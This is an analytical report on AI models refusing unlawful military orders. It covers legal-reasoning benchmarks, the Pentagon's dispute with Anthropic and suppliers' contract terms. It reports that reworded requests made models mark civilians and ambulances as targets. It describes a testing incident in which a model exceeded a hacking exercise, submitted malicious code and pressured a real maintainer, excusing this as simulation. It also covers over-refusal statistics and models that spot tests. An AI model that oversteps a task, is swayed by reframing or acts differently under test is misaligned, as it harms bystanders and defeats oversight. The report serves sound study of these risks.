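A soldier can fulfil the duty to refuse by doing nothing. Some proposals would have machines do much more. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone over a future My Lai and call it a Thompson drone, after the helicopter pilot who intervened in the original massacre. They classify its possible roles by how much discretion it has and how easily the soldiers can ignore it. A drone that only relays pictures is a tool. If it tells the lieutenant that the people in front of him are civilians and urges him to hold fire, it is a coach, whose advice he can ignore. If it can also report him to headquarters, he risks consequences for ignoring it. If it threatens to shoot the soldiers, it is an enforcer, a role based on Thompson's order to his crew to shoot if the soldiers fired.

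Probasco and Jang don't recommend the enforcer, and say that nobody could build a Thompson drone yet. They want commanders to see the choice they face. A coach might not stop a massacre, because soldiers might ignore it or shoot it down. An enforcer might stop one, but it would take the decision away from the soldiers. Probasco and Jang also suspect that senior leaders in Russia and China might turn to such systems to avoid relying on the judgement of junior ranks.

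The argument from divided power supports a drone that refuses unlawful orders and reports them, but not one that forces soldiers to stop. A refusal deprives whoever gave the order of one drone's help. A drone that can force soldiers to stop could also force them to carry on, so whoever controls a fleet of them has gained power over the army. Thompson's threat was safe partly because he was one man with one helicopter and had to answer for what he did.

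Grimal and Pollard go further than Probasco and Jang, arguing that if robots with AI become good enough, the duty to take feasible precautions in attack would oblige armies to use any they have and to respect their refusals. Their robot would continually recalculate whether an attack was proportionate and check that it had the right target. It would also look for human flaws such as revenge or self-preservation behind an order, and reject even a lawful order if it resulted from human error. They develop this argument through scenarios about the most extreme case, the launch of nuclear weapons.

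A robot that refused lawful orders because of the officer's motives would have a power that no private has. An attack on an ammunition store does not become illegal because the major who ordered it hates the enemy, and self-preservation is usually an acceptable reason for an order in war. A machine's guess about someone's state of mind is also a poor basis for overruling a commander. The proposal to split the decision among several systems, each making one determination independently, is more useful. If the systems were independent, this would restore some of the variety that an army loses when it uses copies of one model.

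### Whose duty is it?

Governments have affirmed that accountability for the use of weapons cannot pass to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out. Filler explains why with the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. She loses her command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. By the same reasoning, a commander who sets an AI agent's targets and limits remains responsible for the work it does. The law of war requires commanders to foresee the effects of using a weapon and has never required the weapon itself to have intentions, so commanders should not use an agent whose behaviour they cannot predict.

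This works well for an agent that stays within its limits, but less well when an agent commits a crime that nobody asked for or could have expected. Responsibility then has to reach the agent's designers. Earp and colleagues warn that companies may keep more control over their systems than they admit, while human operators take most of the blame when something goes wrong. In a government that trains or modifies its own models, the designer and the commander may have the same boss, and each can blame the other.

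Kolt describes AI agents as de facto subjects of law, because their actions either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. But an agent can't be punished for breaking a duty, so a person must be responsible for seeing that the duty is met. The designer should be required to build the agent to refuse unlawful orders and must not remove that refusal on request. The commander remains responsible for not giving such orders.

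### Does machine refusal let people off?

If agents refuse illegal orders reliably, people may treat an agent's compliance as proof that an order is legal. Filler has a similar worry when he calls AI a "moral car wash", which lets leaders feel that violence was technically authorised rather than their own decision. A soldier on trial for obeying a manifestly unlawful order could argue that no ordinary person would have spotted the illegality, since an agent that knew every treaty had not objected. This defence would become more convincing as agents improved. Legislators could prevent this defence by specifying that an agent's compliance is not evidence that an order was lawful.

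Holland Michel thinks that machine refusal damages human responsibility even when it works. In his view, a commander whose weapon prevents him from breaking the law hasn't chosen to obey it. The commander is neither complying with the law nor violating it but doing "some third thing", he argues, and the more closely the machine follows the law, the smaller the human's part in following it.

A commander who gives an AI agent a criminal order may be committing an offence even if the agent doesn't carry it out. Under American military law, an officer who tells a sergeant to kill prisoners commits solicitation even if the sergeant refuses. Solicitation involves urging "another" to commit a crime, and an AI agent might not count. But giving the order to an agent is rather like pulling the trigger of a gun that jams, which can be attempted murder. International law is less certain, because the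 Rome Statute punishes ordering a crime only if the crime occurs or someone attempts it. A prosecutor would have to argue that giving the order to the machine was itself the attempt. The agent's log would help by recording what the officer asked for, but Filler cautions that a record of how a system reached its output is only evidence, which people still have to use to hold someone to account.

Holland Michel's objection is stronger for the ordinary officer who means well. Filler cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that people lose the skill of moral judgement without practice. Officers who expect the machine to catch every illegal order have less reason to look for one themselves, and may not notice when the machine misses one. The survey in which American troops were less willing to bomb a city after thinking and writing about their duty gives some support to this, because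 officers lose the occasion for such thinking when a machine does it for them. An army could reduce the risk by making officers record their own judgement of an order's legality before seeing the agent's answer.

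## Can present AI systems recognise an unlawful order and refuse it?

To refuse an unlawful order, an agent must be able to find the relevant law and apply it to the facts, notice when the order breaks it, and act on that judgement. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and high scores on legal questions are a poor predictor of how a model will act.

### Applying the law

AI models' legal reasoning has improved quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. On LegalBench, an older collection of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. Stronger models have come out since. But exam questions state all the facts and reward students for arguing both sides, while an agent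 given an order may lack some of the facts and must still decide whether the order is lawful.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on military law with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the American rules of engagement (which govern when troops may use force) and the US military's ethics regulation. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, and guessing would have scored about 33. The top scorers were Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so today's best models would probably do better.

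The questions are easier than they look. In one, a unit finds a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer simply states the rule of proportionality, so a model can pick it without deciding whether 15 deaths are too many. Even strong models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. The detainee result is a concern because orders to abuse prisoners are among the clearest examples of unlawful orders. But each of the twelve categories has only about 43 questions on average, so a few wrong answers move its score by several points.

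O'Keefe and colleagues also describe research on whether models judge reasonableness as people do. When human jurors decide whether someone was careless to skip a precaution, they give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. The models do the same, though most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. This is mildly encouraging evidence that models could apply the soldier's test, which asks what a person of ordinary sense would have seen. It is weaker evidence that they could meet the stricter standard of a competent military lawyer, which suits an AI agent better.

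### Noticing the problem

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in a position closer to a commander's, giving them 136 battlefield scenarios and asking for a course of action. The scenarios were drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and raised legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Military lawyers wrote the checklists used to grade whether a model identified the legal constraints and whether its recommendation respected them. The table gives the results for five of the nine models.

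| Model | Legal constraints identified | Lawful recommendations | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The best model still recommended something unlawful at about one in twelve opportunities. This does not estimate the rate in ordinary operations, because the researchers built the scenarios around legal dilemmas. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. The leading models mostly erred on fine questions of proportionality, but the smallest ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

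Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mainly because they fail to see that it applies, rather than because they knowingly ignore it. Their evidence is that models that scored high on spotting constraints also scored high on respecting them. But more capable models tend to do better at everything, so this correlation would probably appear whatever the cause. Another weakness is that three of the tested models, which finished first, second and fourth, also graded the legal scores by applying the lawyers' checklists and taking a majority vote.

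The results for small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link can only use a model that fits on board. Engineers often shrink a model further by storing its weights less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its share of lawful recommendations fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. An agency could test one version of a model and deploy a compressed version that makes lawful recommendations far less often.

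Models do much better when a request is obviously unlawful. Hernandez Delgado reports a 2025 experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts written to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on attacking civilians or using banned weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of legally grounded explanations, at 80 per cent. Hernandez Delgado takes this as evidence that law-following AI is feasible but calls the ability brittle.

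An anecdote about the Pentagon's own chatbot, GenAI.mil, points the same way. Futurism's *Strike One* describes a screenshot in which a user asked the chatbot about firing a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. The chatbot called this "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey". A news outlet then found a military source who had received a similar answer. The answer was good, but the question made it easier, because the user asked about legality and said that the survivors were the target. The White House said that the real second strike was meant to destroy the boat. An agent given only coordinates and an instruction to destroy the remaining wreckage would have had much less evidence that the order was unlawful, and a signed legal opinion attached to the order would have made the judgement harder still.

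Few tests have an official ask a model for illegal help. The closest is *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power. It also checks whether the help depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, the people it affects, or whether the user is a person or an AI agent. Shifting power is often lawful, as when a candidate asks for help to win votes, so helping does not necessarily mean helping someone break the law. *PowerBench* cites some support for varying the language. Piedrahita and colleagues (2026) found that eight models favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable towards authoritarian ones when prompted in Mandarin.

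### Refusing a subject and refusing a crime

Models often refuse military requests, but mostly because the subject is military. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions that a soldier might legitimately ask, written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. One model refused 98.2 per cent of the questions outright, and models deflected up to 21.3 per cent without quite refusing. Because the questions were lawful, a high refusal rate shows that a model is cautious about war, but not whether it can recognise an illegal order.

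The paper advocates military models that never refuse, and the Pentagon has also asked its suppliers for low refusal rates. The researchers modified one military model, which raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points and reduced its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2 per cent. A defence ministry that controls its own model could therefore probably remove its limits with little loss of performance. A model that never refused would also carry out unlawful orders, unless its makers had trained it separately to recognise them.

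Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. The leading commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, where the violence and legal problems were comparable, so legality cannot explain the difference. Li and colleagues go too far in calling refusal and legal compliance "completely decoupled", since the three models that refused most also recommended lawful actions most often. But among those three, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended unlawful actions more often when it did answer. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports the opposite failing in civilian life, where models refuse to help people get round rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

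The largest recent test of models in a targeting role is *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Vals AI, an independent company that evaluates models. It covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). In one exercise, the models marked targets in drone footage of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The footage showed soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and most of the images were computer-generated. Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reported that about half the models identified targets as soon as the testers asked.

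The refusals also depended heavily on how the testers framed the request. Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, quotes test results in which Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each selected at least one target 71 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 6 per cent of the time, but its rate rose to 92 per cent when the testers changed the framing without changing the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate rose from 36 to 82 per cent. An official could exploit the same weakness by rewording an unlawful order.

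Picking out targets in drone footage is a lawful part of war, so the models that complied at once were not doing anything a law-following agent must refuse, and an army would count the refusals as a defect. The choice of targets is more troubling, because Vals AI found that models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. The law of war generally protects all of these. The study did not assess targeting accuracy or compliance with that law, so it does not establish how often a weapon using these models would kill someone unlawfully.

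A second exercise looks more like an unlawful order. Models surveyed a battlefield through a drone's camera and reported whether any people were visible. Each time a model reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model saw a picture of the result. An army that fires at whoever is visible breaks one of the most basic rules of war, which is to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Most models carried on after seeing casualties. GPT-6 Astra received 20 such pictures and continued through all 30 locations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, saw people lying on the ground, wrote in its reasoning that it "must not overthink safety", and again reported a human below.

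Models typically refuse to decide on a strike, and the testers did not ask them to, but the models helped with the steps leading up to that decision. In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey and a co-author (2026) criticise the limits that AI companies advertise for the same gap. Those limits concentrate on extreme cases, such as weapons with no human involvement, and divert attention from the tools that already select and rank targets for people to approve.

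### Judging one way and acting another

A model can judge an act correctly and do it anyway. The clearest evidence comes from a July 2026 accident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was usual at the time, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but no real-world harm followed.

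Nobody had ordered the attack. The model chose it as an illegitimate means of doing a legitimate task, which a law-following agent must also avoid. UK AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

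This finding weakens every test that consists of questions. Mythos 5 could have passed an exam on the ethics of hacking and still attacked the maintainer. People show a similar gap. The American troops mostly accepted a duty to disobey unlawful orders but would also have dropped a nuclear bomb on a city. It is doubtful that the cause is the same, because Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor, because a supervisor who reads the reasoning finds an innocent explanation.

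They also recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is unreal. This matters for any test an agency might require before deployment. In the institute's tests of the same scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. They may have become safer or just better at spotting a test, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which. The incident is also a single hacking scenario with no commander and no order, so it shows that a model can act against its own judgement, but not how often this would happen in an army or a ministry.

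### When the order is lawful and the data is wrong

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school beside a military complex in Minab. Wilkins puts the dead at over 150 people, including 123 schoolchildren. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if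 any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

If the press reports are right, someone ordered an attack on a military site, which is lawful, and the strike hit a school because the information about the site was out of date. A perfectly law-following agent with the same information would have had no reason to refuse the order. The strike may still have broken the law, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets. Amnesty International, which Wilkins quotes, called it a serious violation at the least. An agent could prevent that kind of violation only by questioning its data, for instance by checking how old an image is and asking for a newer one before it puts a building on a target list.

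Vals AI tested AI models on satellite pictures of Minab taken in 2024 and 2025, before the strike. EconoTimes reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of 32 trials, and in 72 per cent when the testers changed the framing. Three OpenAI models never marked it under the ordinary request. This was probably reluctance to do the task rather than good judgement, since the same models marked the school in 28 to 41 per cent of trials under the other framing. The exercise shows that a model's willingness to refuse and its ability to tell a school from a target are separate, and that an army needs both. It does not show that an AI model caused the strike, and a human analyst might also misread a school next to a barracks from a single picture.

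Human review is the usual answer to bad data, but it takes time. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry report that the figure now cited for the Maven programme is 5,000 a day, or one every 17 seconds. An army can use many reviewers at once, but each would need time to consult the independent sources that Walker-Munro recommends. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. If a target list calls a school a barracks, neither the AI agent that passes on the list nor the officer who relies on it to approve the target will see an unlawful order.

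## What have governments demanded of AI companies, and what have the companies accepted?

The Pentagon requires its AI suppliers to let it use their models for anything the law permits. A supplier that accepts this "all-lawful-uses" clause gives up any further limits of its own. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to include such a clause in every contract for AI services. OpenAI, Google and xAI have made deals to put their models on classified networks. Anthropic refused the clause, and the lawsuits that followed made much of the negotiation public.

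### A customer that judges its own conduct

Read literally, the clause gives a government no right to use a model unlawfully. Killing prisoners is unlawful, so a model that refused to help would not deny the government anything it had paid for. A company could in principle sell a law-following agent under such a contract without changing the wording.

In practice the customer decides which uses are lawful. Relying on the secret legal opinion on the drug-boat strikes, officials could use a supplier's model to plan those strikes and sincerely report that the department had kept to the contract. The supplier might think the strikes were murder, but to object it would first have to learn about them from a customer whose work is classified, and then dispute a legal opinion it had never seen. Private customers also promise to use AI lawfully, but a bank that launders money cannot issue a binding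 legal opinion that its conduct was lawful.

### Limits on paper and limits in the model

A supplier can make the customer promise not to do certain things, run software that watches for misuse, or train the model to refuse. Anthropic does all three with the commercial version of Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the federal district court in northern California. But the monitoring software for Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. The contract banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not read the Pentagon's prompts.

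A limit in a contract therefore depends on the customer's honesty, or on somebody revealing a breach. Its advantage is that both sides can read it and argue about what it means. A trained refusal stays with the model wherever it is deployed, including on networks the supplier will never see. But the model has to recognise the situation, and models' refusals vary with the wording of a request. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to resolve the problem.

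A customer also cannot inspect a model's training the way its lawyers can read a contract. According to Lawfare, the government argued as part of its case against Anthropic that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. That concern applies to any trained refusal, including a refusal to break the law. A supplier could address this concern by publishing what it trained the model to refuse and letting the customer test the model.

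### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the government's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company had already loosened its usual terms for this customer to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it had kept the two bans.

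In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but would not give up the two bans. Amodei explained why in a series of emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so on this view a promise to obey the law is not enough. For example, an agency can buy commercial data about people, and an AI model could search all of it at a scale that no team of analysts could manage.

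On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. By the undisputed account of another Anthropic executive, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first would treat Anthropic as a danger and the second would treat it as indispensable.

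Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal decision, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems. On the morning of 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

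The Pentagon began moving classified work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts to rule. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's estimate that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case, since any company can fall behind. Using several models would also reduce an army's exposure to one model's errors of legal judgement, although that was not his reason. But it would let the army send a task that one model refuses to another that accepts it.

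### The government's case and the company's

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation rests on the principle that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, and that a private company has no mandate to overrule them. As a practical example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its bans, a call no commander would want to make during an attack.

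He also cited the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made the department doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, makes the general point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its products.

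Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. It argued that it knew its product's failures better than the customer did, and that it had asked for only two restrictions. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it.

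The government's argument is a very good reason to buy from another company, which nobody disputed it could do, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a saboteur. The argument also applies differently to a model that refuses only unlawful orders, because that model would hold officials to rules made by elected legislators. Anthropic's bans, by contrast, covered some conduct that might be legal, so the company was substituting its own judgement for the legislature's. But the maker of a law-following model would still have influenced how it interprets the law, and a Pentagon that distrusted the maker would object to that too.

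### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) explains how the statutes differ. A 2010 measure protects military systems against sabotage by "an adversary", and Anthropic challenged its use in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

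In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. The government had since retreated from its suggestion that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

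In Washington, two of the three judges reached the opposite result on 25 September, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 statute does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote. Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch, but Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not make do with models "trapped in amber". He also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation.

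The courts disagree less than it seems, because the two statutes differ. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. But on free speech, the courts considered much the same events and reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted. Lin relied on what officials had said and done at the time, and on their wish to make an example of the company. The majority gave more weight to the clause the company had refused and deferred more to the executive on national security.

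The majority's reading of two words matters most for law-following AI. The statute covers someone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the court took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. CCIA, a computer industry association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this treats openly agreed licence terms like sabotage. The court's reading could also cover a company that trains its model to refuse an order the Pentagon considers lawful. The secretary would still have to find that the danger is significant before such a refusal counted as a supply-chain risk.

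Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in the October brief that Vincent describes. They wrote that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", because no other court can revisit it.

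On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample for this prediction. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 statute remains in force.

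### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement to work on classified networks hours after Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which reproduces part of the contract. OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It also announced three limits: no use of the system for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens.

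The contract ties these limits to existing law. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon writes its own policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement rather than direct human control. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive, in a sentence about testing, but none for the rules that would require human control. This matters now because the president has ordered a new version of the directive.

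OpenAI revised the agreement within days. The language it published on 2 March bars the department from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers personal data that the government buys from commercial sources, which addresses part of Amodei's concern about gaps in the law. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the system. The word "intentionally" leaves room for information about Americans that an agency collects while targeting foreigners, and the bulk phone records programme showed how broadly government lawyers can interpret a surveillance rule.

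The company relies more on its technical control of the model than on these words. It runs the model in the cloud and supplies no copies for drones or other devices. Its own software, which it can update, checks for forbidden uses, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the government. It could end the contract if the department broke the terms. These are real advantages over Anthropic's earlier arrangement, in which Anthropic could see nothing. But OpenAI goes too far in concluding that its models cannot power autonomous weapons. A drone with a working data link could take instructions from a model in the cloud, so the safeguard also depends on OpenAI's monitoring and on what the cleared staff do if they find a violation.

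It is less clear what happens if the model refuses a task. According to press reports from the time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would not force the company to make a model do something it had refused. The published contract extract contains no such promise. On its page, OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and does not have to supply models without safety training. These terms protect the model's refusals only as long as OpenAI wants to keep them.

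### "Minimal refusal rates"

Contract papers released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit suggest that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated contract, P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models", defined in the document as models made for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, records that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

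OpenAI says that the document was an early draft from the department, that the company rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. The news outlet had asked only for signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested that "wires crossing" might explain the release, then stopped answering questions. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version, and the Pentagon said that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase.

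The denial may well be accurate, since agencies do release the wrong papers and both parties to the contract now agree. The final text would settle the question, but neither party has published it. A later version for classified networks, dated 27 February, has the same heading on testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. Even if the denial is accurate, somebody at the Pentagon wrote the request into a contract document.

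The request may have had a legitimate purpose, since an army has good reason to complain about a model that refuses to answer lawful questions about explosives. But a target for the overall refusal rate also rewards a supplier for removing refusals that the law requires. A better contract would require a low refusal rate for lawful requests and a high one for unlawful requests.

### Google and xAI

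Less is public about the other suppliers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that Google and xAI, like OpenAI and Anthropic, signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025 and later agreed to extend the work to classified networks. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that xAI and OpenAI had both accepted a compromise that combined references to existing law with agreed safety mechanisms, and that Anthropic had rejected it (Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*).

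Press reports in April 2026 described Google's classified agreement as covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the system is not intended for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions, according to the reports, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings if the government asks. If the reports are right, Google's limits are statements of intention, and the contract gives the government a way to change what the model refuses.

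The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February contract. The Google and xAI papers released so far have no such section, but they do not include those companies' classified agreements. Opinion inside the companies varied, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

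### What the companies tell their models

Besides the contracts that bind their customers, the companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they use them in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a much longer version in January 2026. OpenAI calls its the Model Spec and has revised it repeatedly since 2024. The table compares the January 2026 constitution with the December 2025 Model Spec.

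| Matter | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal orders | Claude should respect the rule of law and act as a conscientious professional would, but has no absolute ban on illegal acts in general | The model must not engage in illegal activity, whatever a developer or user tells it |
| Seizures of power | Claude must never help anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate control, and should use judgement in lesser cases | OpenAI will not let anyone use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life |
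| Orders from the company | Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power even if Anthropic asks | The highest rules come from OpenAI's own published document and policies, and no message in a conversation can override them |
| Reporting wrongdoing | Claude should, for now, practically never report to outsiders without authorisation | The model must not act as an enforcer of the law, for instance by whistleblowing |

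OpenAI's rule on illegal activity is the closer of the two to law-following AI, because it is a flat prohibition that overrides any customer's instructions. Its weakness in government service is that it gives no method for deciding what the law is when an official produces a signed legal opinion, so a model could comply with the rule whether it accepted or rejected the opinion.

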